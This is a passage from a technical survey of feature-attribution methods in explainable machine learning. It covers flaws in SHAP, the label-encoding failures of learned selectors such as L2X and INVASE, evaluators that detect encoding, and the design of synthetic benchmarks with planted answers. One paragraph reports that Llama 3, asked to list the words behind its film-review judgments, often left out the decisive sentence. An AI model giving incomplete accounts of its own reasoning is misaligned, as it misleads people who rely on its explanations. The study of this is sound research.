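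The same group's 2026 overview, by Létoffé and colleagues, includes a three-feature classifier in which the first feature alone determines the prediction but scores 0, while the other two score 0.083 and −0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so sudden jumps in output aren't the cause.

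One possible defence is that these scores correctly measure something different. The tree's output is 0.25 above its average, and Shapley values divide that difference among the features. The zero for x₁ is the average of two real effects with opposite signs, so it doesn't mean that x₁ has no influence. Sarpong and Commey support this kind of defence in their survey. They consider the question of which of two methods is correct usually ill-posed unless we first choose the conditions the methods should satisfy.

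*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to two other objections. The first is that other versions of Shapley values exist. Létoffé and colleagues' 2025 paper partly answers this by showing that a version with a single baseline also misleads. The second is that the critics rely on small, artificial examples. The 2023 report replies that calculating exact values for the complex classifiers used in practice is unrealistic, and that its initial experiments on publicly available classifiers also found misleading scores. These replies don't show how often the problem affects large models.

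Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for model classes as rich as typical neural networks, any method that satisfies completeness and linearity may do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy these conditions. They recommend defining the task concretely, because running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then work better than a complex attribution method.

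The defence correctly describes what the SHAP scores measure, but it doesn't help someone who reads a zero as "this feature didn't matter". In a test of which features determine the output, SHAP's ranking for the tree is wrong.

### The proposed repair

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values in explanation "fundamentally flawed". By 2025, Létoffé and colleagues had traced the fault to the quantity that SHAP assigns to each set of features, and they kept the Shapley formula. They replace the expected output with one of two alternatives:

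- The similarity version uses the share of inputs matching x on the set that also have the same output as x. This is the fixed-label score from the previous section.
- The sufficiency version uses 1 if the set fixes the output and 0 otherwise.

For the regression tree, the similarity version gives scores of ½ and 0, and the sufficiency version gives 1 and 0. The sufficiency version never misleads in the group's sense, because a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The similarity version lacks this guarantee, but it is easy to run because we only have to give the existing SHAP software a model that returns 1 when the output matches the original and 0 otherwise.

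Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees, with 112 inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version did so for none. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about ordinary models because the trees came from an earlier paper about SHAP's failures. The sufficiency version is also harder to compute, being NP-hard for some logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time, though it is still fast for models written out as tables.

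For Patient 4, who smokes, has high blood pressure and is over 60, the sufficiency version gives ⅔ to smoking and ⅙ each to high blood pressure and age. This seems better than counting explanations, which gave those two features 0.5 each.

But even these scores don't always lead to a correct selection. For AND, the sufficiency version gives each bit ½ at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Either bit alone determines the output at (0, 0), but both are needed at (1, 1). Because the scores are the same, no rule that uses only the scores can return a correct smallest set for both inputs. So the scores don't meet Afchar and colleagues' requirement that selection follow from attribution.

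In a July talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) still called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors a myth.

### Features that determine one another

One feature in a table often determines another, as age determines life stage. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, August 2026) uses such dependencies to keep impossible inputs out of Shapley calculations. In its loan example, a 35-year-old applicant is "middle" and a 63-year-old is "older". Kernel SHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, may combine the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from another applicant. RelShap sets the life stage to "middle" whenever it keeps the age of 35. For this applicant, the score for life stage drops from 0.23 to zero, and age becomes the top feature.

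RelShap finds the dependencies in the database's structure, the query that built the table and the data itself. It saves time by treating feature sets as equivalent when they determine the same features. For example, if a determines b, it needs to evaluate only one of {a} and {a, b}.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. Their model returned 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. If age and life stage contradicted each other, the model added an extra amount that depended on life stage. Real applicants had no such contradictions, so the output for them depended only on age. The researchers increased the extra amount in steps and recorded which feature got the larger score.

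| Method | Feature sets that led to an impossible combination |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Conditional SHAP estimates the distribution of the absent features given the features it keeps, and ManifoldShap is designed to stay close to the observed data. Both still ranked life stage first for a substantial fraction of applicants. Kernel SHAP ranked it first more often as the extra amount grew, while RelShap always ranked age first. The test adds the extra amount only for impossible inputs, which RelShap never evaluates, so the result confirms that RelShap avoids those inputs but doesn't show that its scores are right in other respects.

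The answer key is also stricter than functional dependence. If everyone in the "older" group is over 50, life stage alone determines the output for a 63-year-old. {age} and {life stage} are then both correct smallest sets, but only {age} is marked correct in the key.

Dependencies that run in both directions are harder to handle. If smoking and prescriptions determine each other, RelShap treats them as interchangeable and gives them equal scores, so we can't tell from the scores which column the model uses.

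Impossible combinations were common on other data too. Lee and colleagues evaluated nine datasets. On those without additional rules about allowed values, 64% to 74% of the feature sets that standard estimators used broke at least one dependency, depending on the estimator. But RelShap's explanations rely on correct dependencies, and Lee and colleagues warn that small datasets can suggest false ones. Users therefore have to check those dependencies before relying on the scores.

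## Why good predictions do not validate a learned feature selector

LIME and Shapley methods run the model many times for each prediction they explain. Selector-predictors avoid this by training a selector network to choose the features, together with a predictor network that receives only those features. An accurate predictor does not show that the selector chose well, because the selector computes its choice from the whole input. The choice can therefore reveal the label, whatever the values of the chosen features.

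### How L2X and INVASE learn to select

The best-known selector-predictors are L2X (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018, *Learning to Explain*) and INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019). In both, the selector turns an input x into a mask s, a list with 1 for each feature the selector keeps and 0 for each feature it drops. The predictor receives the masked input x ⊙ s, where a zero or a special mask value replaces each dropped feature, and returns a probability for each label.

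In L2X, the user sets the number of kept features, k, in advance:

maximise E[log Pred(Y | X ⊙ s)], where s keeps k features

Y is the output of the model to be explained. Gradient-based training can't directly handle an all-or-nothing choice to keep or drop a feature, so during training Chen and colleagues replace that choice with k random draws. Each draw spreads a weight across the features, and they multiply each feature by the largest weight it received. After training, the explanation is the k features that the selector scores highest.

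INVASE has no fixed number, but subtracts a penalty λ for each kept feature:

maximise E[log Pred(Y | X ⊙ s) − λ|s|]

Here |s| is the number of features kept. The selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept, so |s| can vary between inputs. Yoon and colleagues also train a third network, the baseline, which makes training more stable but doesn't change which selections are best.

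Chen and colleagues derive their objective from mutual information. In theory, the best k features for an input are those whose values make the model's output most probable. But *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation requires the predictor to return the true probability of the label given the kept values. Joint training doesn't ensure this, because the predictor only receives inputs that this selector has masked. It therefore learns the probability of the label given both the kept values and the fact that the selector kept those features. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes the L2X objective as a lower bound on the likelihood of the labels when the removed features are set to zero. A high value of this objective therefore shows that the two networks predict well together, which they can do even when the selection is wrong.

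### A mask that gives away the label

Afchar and colleagues give an example in an appendix with two classes and one kept feature. The selector computes the label from the full input, then keeps feature 1 for class 0 and feature 2 for class 1. The predictor ignores the feature's value and identifies the class from which feature was kept. Every prediction is correct, but the selection does not show which features the label depends on.

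In the heart-risk example, the selector could keep the smoking answer for low-risk patients and the blood pressure answer for high-risk patients. We code "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1 so the predictor can always distinguish a kept answer from a zero.

| Patient | Output | Feature the selector keeps | Smallest set that fixes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | blood pressure | smoking |
| 2 | high | blood pressure | blood pressure and age |
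| 3 | low | smoking | smoking and blood pressure, or smoking and age |

All three selections are wrong. Any two of the three features could serve as the signals, in either order, so six such codes give perfect predictions. For C classes and k kept features, Afchar and colleagues' selector keeps one of C features to signal the class, plus the same k − 1 other features every time. This works whenever the input has at least C + k − 1 features.

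People who develop selector-predictors often show that their models are nearly as accurate as a network that uses every feature. The construction passes that test because its selector has used every feature.

L2X's objective doesn't favour the correct selection over a code if k is large enough for both to predict perfectly. If k is too small, the objective favours the code. With k = 1, no single answer determines the output for Patients 2 and 3, so the networks can predict perfectly only by using the mask as a signal.

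INVASE's penalty can favour the code even without a limit on the number of features. Suppose all eight combinations of answers are equally common. The smallest correct set has one feature for the four combinations with smoking and two for the other four, an average of 1.5. A code could keep nothing for high risk and one feature for low risk, which is an average of 3/8. Both predict perfectly, so the log-probability term is zero and only the penalty differs:

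- correct selection: −1.5λ
- code: −0.375λ

The code scores higher for every positive λ. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that if the label is an exact function of the features and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under such a penalty keeps at most one feature per input. Noisy labels don't prevent this kind of signalling, because different masks can stand for different probabilities.

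These results describe the best possible solutions, which training may not reach. But Afchar and colleagues report that INVASE did return very sparse masks that correlated with the labels and were unrelated to the correct features. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X classified digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that used the whole image.

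### Scoring the selection with a separate predictor

Retraining a new predictor on the selector's masked images wouldn't expose the code, because the new predictor could learn it too. Jethani and colleagues therefore score the selector's choices with an evaluator, EVAL-X, trained on randomly masked images. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the input, so the mask carries no information about the label. With enough data and a flexible enough network, EVAL-X learns the true probability of the label given the values of any set of features.

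They use the same idea to train a selector, REAL-X. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, while the selector learns to keep a few features from which that predictor can predict the label. They also built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's training techniques but trains the two networks jointly, to check that any improvement came from training them separately.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor on MNIST | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
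|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixel L2X selects predicts the digit little better than a random guess among ten digits. INVASE's drop is harder to interpret because INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation.

L2X's accuracy also fell under EVAL-X, from 75.0% to 54.0%, on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This is evidence that REAL-X's selections are useful to doctors, though not that they match what a particular model relies on.

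### Leaving out the feature that decides

A selector can also keep a relevant feature but hide the reason it matters. The shop in the earlier example refuses refunds only for electrical items without a receipt. Suppose a selector keeps the receipt feature for electrical items and nothing for other items. The predictor can return "refund" when the mask is empty and otherwise decide by whether there is a receipt. The predictor is then always right, although the selector never keeps the item type. A refused customer would learn only that she had no receipt. That doesn't explain the refusal, because 90% of customers without a receipt get their money back.

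Jethani and colleagues call the item type in such a case a control flow feature, because it determines which other features matter. They prove that a sparsity penalty favours leaving such features out. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level may make a heart scan the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. If the selector keeps only the scan or the X-ray, a doctor can't tell why that image was relevant. On synthetic data with a planted control flow feature, REAL-X kept the feature for every input, while L2X and INVASE kept it for 24% to 62% of inputs.

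Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give one definition that covers both failures. An explanation consists of a set of features v and their values a. It encodes if, with positive probability, the selector returns a v and a for which

P(Y | x_v = a, selector chose v) ≠ P(Y | x_v = a)

For the refused customer, the probability of a refund is 0 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The difference comes from information in the choice of features, not in their values.

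A selection that is correct under exact functional dependence can't encode, because the kept values already determine the output and the choice of features adds no information about it. However, a selector that doesn't encode can still be incorrect. For example, a selector that always keeps only age doesn't encode, since its choice never varies, but age alone doesn't determine heart risk.

### Which evaluations detect encoding

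Puli and colleagues call an evaluation a weak detector if it never gives its best possible score to an explanation that encodes. They call it a strong detector if it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

Puli and colleagues test evaluations on three fair bits, a, b and c. The label copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, with a 10% chance of error. The encoding explanation keeps whichever bit the label copies and leaves out c. By their description, two existing evaluations, ROAR and FRESH, check how well the features an explanation leaves out predict the label. Here those are c and the bit the label didn't copy, which don't help predict the label. Both evaluations therefore give the encoding explanation a perfect score, so they aren't even weak detectors.

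EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. The scores below are its average log-probabilities of the label for this example. Higher is better.

| Features kept | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c and the bit that the label copies | no | −0.33 |
| only the bit that the label copies | yes | −0.44 |
| always a | no | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 |

If an explanation may select only one feature, the best score goes to one that encodes, even though a non-encoding explanation would score higher without that limit. REAL-X's selector maximises nearly the same quantity, so it can still encode when the limit is too tight. Puli and colleagues confirmed this on images with four patches, in which a colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal picture on the right supplied the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X chose the same patch as the encoding explanation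 for every image in the dataset.

Puli and colleagues' own evaluation, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score, equal to a weight α times the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the kept values. This information is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the three-bit example it is about 0.10, so with α = 20, the value they use, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69 here, the score for predicting without any features, so a lower score indicates encoding.

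The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector requires a large enough α, and how large depends on the explanations compared. STRIPE-X with a fixed α could therefore miss slight encoding. But if α is large, small errors in estimating the mutual information can make a good explanation score badly.

Encoding also occurs outside networks trained as selectors. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word it had used. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and then either ended or told the reader to swap the two adjectives. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, well below the threshold of −0.69.

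Some later methods add terms to the training objective to discourage encoding. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) presents one such method, DoRaR, and gives examples in which another method, VIBI, encodes predictions and DoRaR doesn't. When DoRaR and REAL-X each kept 128 pixels of small colour photographs, REAL-X's pixels were widely scattered and DoRaR's were concentrated in areas that looked meaningful. The paper acknowledges that preferring the concentrated pixels is subjective, and a concentrated selection can still encode predictions.

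### Checking a learned selector

The easiest check is to score the kept features with a predictor trained separately on randomly masked inputs. If the question is about a particular model, the predictor should learn that model's outputs instead of the recorded labels. A large drop in accuracy, like L2X's on MNIST, is a clear warning, but a small drop is weaker evidence that the selector works. On one of Jethani and colleagues' synthetic datasets, INVASE left out the control flow feature for 62% of inputs, but its area under the curve fell only from 0.886 to 0.868. The check also doesn't penalise unnecessary features, because if the predictor is accurate, keeping every feature scores at least as well as keeping fewer.

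The evaluator, EVAL-X, can also be wrong. Jethani and colleagues compared it with 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of 11 features. EVAL-X underestimated the area under the curve by at most 0.027, but that was enough to reverse the order of L2X and INVASE on one dataset. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Comparing selections with planted answers catches errors that hardly affect accuracy, such as omitting control flow features or selecting unnecessary features. It works best when the correct set varies between inputs. If every input has the same correct set, a selector can pass by returning one fixed list. Afchar and colleagues complain that many tests of selector-predictors are close to this case. A selector that passes on planted data may still fail on other tasks, because it must be retrained for each one and may then learn a code.

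A third check does not require known answers. For each input, Afchar and colleagues find the other inputs with the same values on its selected features, and require that the selections for those inputs contain no additional features. The heart-risk code fails this check because it selects blood pressure for Patient 1 but smoking for Patient 3, who has the same blood pressure answer. In their experiments, 37.5% of L2X's selections and 61.3% of INVASE's passed.

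This check can reject correct answers. Patient 4, the smoker who matches Patient 2 on blood pressure and age, needs only smoking. Smoking isn't in Patient 2's selection, so a perfect selector would fail. A weaker check, requiring only that Patient 4's selection be no larger than Patient 2's, would accept all correct smallest sets, but it would also accept a code that keeps one feature for everyone.

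Comparing outputs as well is safer. Patients 1 and 3 give the same blood pressure answer but have different risks, so blood pressure alone can't account for either prediction. But a selector that keeps every feature for every input passes both the output comparison and Afchar and colleagues' check. On continuous data, nearly every selection may pass, because few inputs share exactly the same values.

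## Building synthetic data whose relevant features are known

To test instance-wise selection, we need data in which the correct set of features varies between inputs and is known for each one. Afchar and colleagues choose these sets first, then arrange the data points so that functional dependence makes them correct.

### Planting answers on the corners of a cube

They build each dataset in five steps:

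1. Choose a set of features J and put points on the corners of a cube with one dimension for each feature in J. With one feature the cube is a line segment with a point at each end, and with two it is a square. All the corners have the same values on the features outside J, so those features can't distinguish one corner from another.
2. Label the corners 0 or 1 so that corners joined by an edge have opposite labels. This is always possible. Each feature in J takes two values on the cube, so we can count how many of a corner's features take the higher value and use label 1 if the count is odd. Moving along an edge changes the count by one. On a square, this rule is XOR.
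3. Add more cubes with other choices of J, and never reuse a coordinate value on any axis. Points from different cubes then never match on any feature, so one cube can't change another's answers.
4. Delete each corner with a fixed probability, so that the answer varies within a cube as well as between cubes.
5. Replace each remaining point with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud centred on it. The data become continuous, and gradient methods have slopes to measure.

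After the first three steps, J is the only smallest set at every corner of its cube. If we leave out a feature in J, the neighbour along that feature matches the corner on every other feature but has the opposite label, so the other features can't determine the label. By the hierarchy property, no subset of them can either. J is enough to determine the label because no other point has the same values on all of J.

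Complete cubes are hard for methods that examine features one at a time. Within a cube, if we know all but one of the features in J, two corners remain, and they have opposite labels. Knowing fewer features also leaves equal numbers of each label, so only the full set helps predict the label.

Afchar and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets in which every answer is a single feature and 1,000 in which answers vary in size, plus 100 for tuning. They gradually raised the number of features from 2 to 11, so a method may have to choose among up to 2,048 sets of features for each point.

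### A worked example in two dimensions

One of their datasets combines a square with a line segment along the first feature. The table lists its six points, one way of labelling them, and the answers before and after we delete B. We added the deletion to illustrate the fourth step.

| Point | (x₁, x₂) | Label | Answer with all six points | Answer without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.375, 0) | 0 | {1, 2} | {2} |
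| B | (−0.125, 0) | 1 | {1, 2} | deleted |
| C | (−0.375, 0.25) | 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| D | (−0.125, 0.25) | 0 | {1, 2} | {1} |
| E | (0.125, −0.25) | 0 | {1} | {1} |
| F | (0.375, −0.25) | 1 | {1} | {1} |

Without B, the square is the three-point XOR from earlier, so A and D need only one feature each. This requires the separate coordinates, because if the segment were also at x₂ = 0, A would match F on the second feature and still need both.

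For the last step, Afchar and colleagues typically use a standard deviation of half the spacing between coordinates, which is 0.125 here. The function to explain is the probability of label 1 at x:

f(x) = Σ_{j: yⱼ = 1} N(x; cⱼ, s²) / Σⱼ N(x; cⱼ, s²)

where N(x; cⱼ, s²) is the height at x of the Gaussian centred on point cⱼ, s is its standard deviation and yⱼ is the point's label. The clouds overlap, so no set of features fixes the label exactly, and we need the relaxed definition. The highest class probabilities at the five remaining centres are:

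| Centre | No features | x₁ | x₂ | Both | Smallest set that reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.88 | {2} |
| C | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.79 | {1, 2} |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.88 | {1} |
| E | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.88 | {1} |
| F | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.88 | {1} |

A threshold of 0.75 recovers the planted answer at every centre. With wider clouds, the planted answers would no longer all hold. At a standard deviation of 0.25, equal to the spacing, label 1 has a probability of only 0.45 at the centre of C, where the planted label is 1. A designer can calculate a table like this one to check whether the planted answers still hold with the noise included.

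### Checking the rule for deleted corners

Afchar and colleagues' rule for the fourth step is that a corner's answer is the set of directions in which it still has neighbours after the deletions. The rule is right for the square above but can fail for cubes with four or more dimensions. The following check is not in their paper.

We can write the corners of a four-dimensional cube as four bits and label each corner 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If we delete only 0100, 0010 and 0001, the one remaining neighbour of 0000 is 1000. These two corners differ in the first bit, so the rule gives {1}. But the first feature alone doesn't determine the label, because 0000 has label 0 while 0111, which also starts with 0, has label 1.

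Adding the second feature is enough. Of the four corners that start with 00, we deleted 0010 and 0001, and the remaining two, 0000 and 0011, have the same label. By symmetry, {1, 3} and {1, 4} also work. Every correct answer must contain the first feature, because 1000 matches 0000 on all the others and has the opposite label. The true smallest sets are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, while the rule gives a single answer with one feature.

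In a complete cube, J is enough because no two corners have the same values on it. After deletions, the rule can return a smaller set, and several corners may match on that set. Matching corners two steps away have the same label, so they cause no problem, but those three steps away have the opposite label, and the rule misses them because it checks only corners one step away. The rule is safe for a corner that has lost at most two neighbours and still has at least one.

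If a corner has no neighbours left, the rule gives the empty set, which can't be correct if the dataset contains both labels. If that corner belongs to a segment or a square, any single feature determines its label, so there are as many tied answers as features.

The rule's failure rate depends on the deletion probability p, which the paper doesn't specify. In a four-dimensional cube, the failure at 0000 requires exactly one surviving neighbour and one surviving corner three steps away that matches 0000 on the rule's set. Any surviving corner has this kind of failure with probability 4(1 − p)²p³, which is about 3.5% if p is ¼ and 12.5% if p is ½.

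Afchar and colleagues restrict their study to points with a unique smallest set, which would exclude 0000 in this example. Their written procedure has no step for finding and removing points that lack one, although the code released with the paper (Deezer, 2021) may include such a step. The example is a reason to check an answer key before using it, but it doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

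The check is easy to program. For each point, we go through the sets of features from smallest to largest and compare the labels of all the points that match it on each set. We stop at the first size where some set fixes the label, and record every set of that size that does. With 11 features and 50 points, this takes at most about 5 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. If we record several sets for a point, we can drop the point or accept any of those sets as correct. The same program would catch other mistakes, such as two cubes that share a coordinate by accident.

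### Formulas that switch between features

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on data from formulas instead of hand-placed points. Three of their four datasets have ten independent features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula g gives the log-odds of label 1, so its probability is e^g / (1 + e^g):

- XOR: g = x₁x₂
- orange skin: g = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4
- nonlinear additive: g = −100 sin(2x₁) + 2|x₂| + x₃ + e^(−x₄)

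Each answer key lists the features in its formula, which are the first two for XOR and the first four for the others. Each key is global, meaning it is the same for every input.

Functional dependence sometimes gives a different answer from these keys. In the orange-skin data, label 1 is more likely when the squares of the four features add up to more than 4. If x₁ = 2.5, its square is 6.25, so the first feature alone determines which label is more likely. Near the centre, where every feature is close to zero, all four are needed. If we explain the probability instead of the more likely label, all four features are needed at almost every input. Before writing the key, a tester must therefore decide which output the methods are explaining.

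The additive formula as printed has a bigger problem, because its first term ranges from −100 to 100 while the other three add up to about 3 on average. By a rough calculation, the sign of sin(2x₁) gives the more likely label for about 99% of inputs. With a small tolerance, the feature set {1} would therefore be enough for nearly all inputs, but the answer key lists four features.

This also weakens a check on the model. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and judged from its error rate that it had learned the important features and ignored the rest. On the additive data, a network could ignore x₂, x₃ and x₄ and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. Low attribution scores for those features would then be correct.

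In the fourth dataset, which is instance-wise, x₁ comes from one of two Gaussians, centred on −3 and 3. The label follows the orange-skin formula on features 2 to 5 if x₁ comes from one Gaussian, and the additive formula on features 6 to 9 if it comes from the other. The key contains x₁ and the four features in use. Without x₁, the key would reward selectors that hide the control flow feature. The paper contradicts itself on which centre goes with which formula, so anyone who rebuilds the data should take the key from the code that generates the labels.

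The switch is slightly imprecise. If each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, about one value of x₁ in 740 falls on the wrong side of zero. The probability of the label given all the features therefore depends very slightly on all nine, and the five-feature answer key is correct only within a tolerance.

Every input in the switch dataset has five relevant features. This suits L2X, which needs a fixed number, but the dataset can't test whether a method chooses the right number for each input, as Yoon and colleagues designed INVASE to do. A dataset that switches between XOR and orange skin can test this, because the correct set has three features for some inputs and five for others, counting the switch.

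### Known distributions and exact Shapley values

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, which uses scores instead of sets as its main ground truth. XAI-Bench draws its features from distributions for which we know the conditional distribution of any features given the rest. For example, suppose two jointly normal features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If the second equals x₂, the first is normally distributed with mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². A tester can therefore calculate a trained model's Shapley values without guessing how the absent features behave. With real data, we would have to estimate the conditional distributions, often from very few matching rows.

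In most of the experiments, a single setting ρ controls the correlation between every pair of features. The labels usually come from a sum of separate functions of the features. In the nonlinear additive version, for example, the sum is sin(x₁) + |x₂| + x₃² + e^(x₄), and a fifth feature has no effect. In the piecewise linear version, the features interact because their weights depend on whether the features add up to a positive number. Unlike the cubes, the other versions can't test whether a method handles interactions in the labeling rule.

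Each instance has its own true Shapley values, which are unique once we fix the model, the data distribution and the treatment of absent features. How we treat absent features can change which attribution method scores best. Sampling their values conditional on the known ones can credit a correlated feature that the model never uses, while sampling them independently of the known ones doesn't. Liu and colleagues implement both versions and recommend independent sampling for explaining a model's decision, such as a refused loan.

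The table shows some of the results. Two columns give the correlation between each method's scores and the true Shapley values. The other column gives the method's score on a version of ROAR, which retrains the model after removing the features that the method ranks highest. Higher is better in every column. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features, and MAPLE fits a local model using similar training examples.

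| Method | Match with Shapley values, additive data | Match with Shapley values, simulated wine data | ROAR, simulated wine data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.549 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 | 0.664 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.698 |

SHAPR does best in the first two columns, as expected, because it estimates much the same quantity as the key. But on the wine data its ROAR score is the lowest in the table, below the score for random attributions. A close match with Shapley values therefore shows that a method approximates them well, but we need other evidence that it finds the features on which the output depends. L2X's poor results are weak evidence of how well it can perform, because Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples, compared with 1 million in the original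 work.

Liu and colleagues measured how well each method's attributions matched the change in expected output when they removed one feature at a time. On linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores generally fell as the correlation between features rose, and LIME's fell by up to about 90% when ρ reached 0.99. MAPLE's scores stayed fairly stable on two datasets but were much worse when the model was a decision tree.

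To make the wine data, Liu and colleagues measured the covariances of 11 features in a real dataset, drew Gaussian samples with the same covariances, and labelled the samples with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real wines. This is more realistic than using an invented formula, but it doesn't provide a short list of features known to be relevant. The Shapley values are calculated from the model under test, so they are a ground truth about that model. Calculating them takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

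### Tables built with copulas

Many real columns don't have a bell-shaped distribution. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a copula, which describes how features depend on one another separately from the distribution of each one. With a Gaussian copula, we draw correlated normal values, convert each to its percentile, and look up the value at that percentile in the distribution we want for that column. A table can then have a skewed income column and an evenly spread age column that are still correlated.

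The synthetic tables have three kinds of features. Informative features enter the formula for the label, redundant features are random weighted sums of informative ones, and nuisance features are pure noise. Any other feature that scores below the nuisance features is worth checking. An S-shaped curve converts the formula's result into a probability, and a threshold converts the probability into a label, so without added noise the informative features determine the label exactly.

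The ground truth is mainly global, because it consists of the coefficients in the formula. Barr and colleagues say they can provide ground truth for individual inputs in some cases where the model receives only informative features. Redundant features also allow more than one correct answer. With two informative features and two redundant ones, any two of the four almost always determine the other two. At an input where the label depends on both informative features, each of the six possible pairs determines the label, so accepting only the informative pair would count correct answers as wrong.

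It is worth working out what a formula does over the actual range of the data. One of theirs is

cos(πx₁²/180) − sin(πx₂/180) + x₁x₂

with both features between −1 and 1. Over that range, the cosine stays within 0.0002 of 1 and the sine within 0.018 of 0. The formula is therefore almost exactly 1 + x₁x₂, a smooth version of XOR.

Barr and colleagues used this formula to see how correlation affects SHAP. When the two features had a correlation of 0.5, the SHAP scores appeared to shrink. When they gave SHAP the uncorrelated data as its reference, but kept the network trained on correlated data, the scores looked essentially the same as without correlation. The correlation had changed the average output with which SHAP compares each prediction, and the network had not learned a bias.

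Another experiment added two redundant and two nuisance features and retrained the network. The SHAP scores changed considerably, and summing the scores of all the features didn't recover the original values. This could be a fault in SHAP, but the new network may also have relied on the redundant features, in which case different scores would be correct.

### Choosing the settings

These designs provide different kinds of answers, so their results aren't directly comparable.

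| Design | Does the answer vary by input? | Form of the answer | Is it unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with deleted corners | yes | set | by design, but needs checking |
| L2X's XOR, orange-skin and additive data | no | set | the key lists one set |
| L2X's switch data | yes | set of five | yes, with a small tolerance |
| XAI-Bench | yes | Shapley values | yes, once the treatment of absent features is fixed |
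| Copula tables | mostly no | coefficients, or scores in some cases | not with redundant features |

A designer who builds a new dataset has to choose several settings, each of which can expose a different weakness:

- **Number of features.** If each answer is a single feature, guessing succeeds half the time with 2 features but only 9% of the time with 11. More features also show whether a method becomes too slow or has to rely on rough sampling.
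- **Noise.** A little noise shows whether a method's threshold can separate real effects from small ones. Too much changes the correct answers, as it did at point C.
- **Correlation.** Correlation separates methods that draw absent values independently from those that respect the known values, and it can also plant a suppressor variable.
- **Interaction order.** This is the number of features that must be considered together. A method that examines single features can solve a line segment but not a square, and one that stops at pairs can't solve a complete three-dimensional cube.
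- **Redundancy.** Duplicate features reveal whether a method picks one, splits the credit or drops both. The key must accept every correct set.
- **Variation between inputs.** Deleted corners and switches catch methods that return the same features every time. Varying the size of the correct set also catches methods that always return the same number.

Changing one setting at a time makes failures easier to explain. If a method fails on a dataset with 11 features, strong correlation and many duplicates, we can't tell which of the three caused the failure. We could instead start from a case that the method solves and raise only the correlation to see whether the method then fails.

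## Making sure the tested model relies on the planted features

A network trained on data with planted features may learn to use only some of them, in which case the answer key is wrong about that network.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed that a trained network can ignore features designed to be relevant. They used two training images, one per class. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another near the lower-right edge. By design, both objects in each image are relevant. A trained network classified both images correctly. The researchers then tested it on images containing just one of the objects. The network was 100% accurate on the edge objects but 50% accurate on the central ones, which is chance. The researchers concluded that the network had completely ignored the central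 objects.

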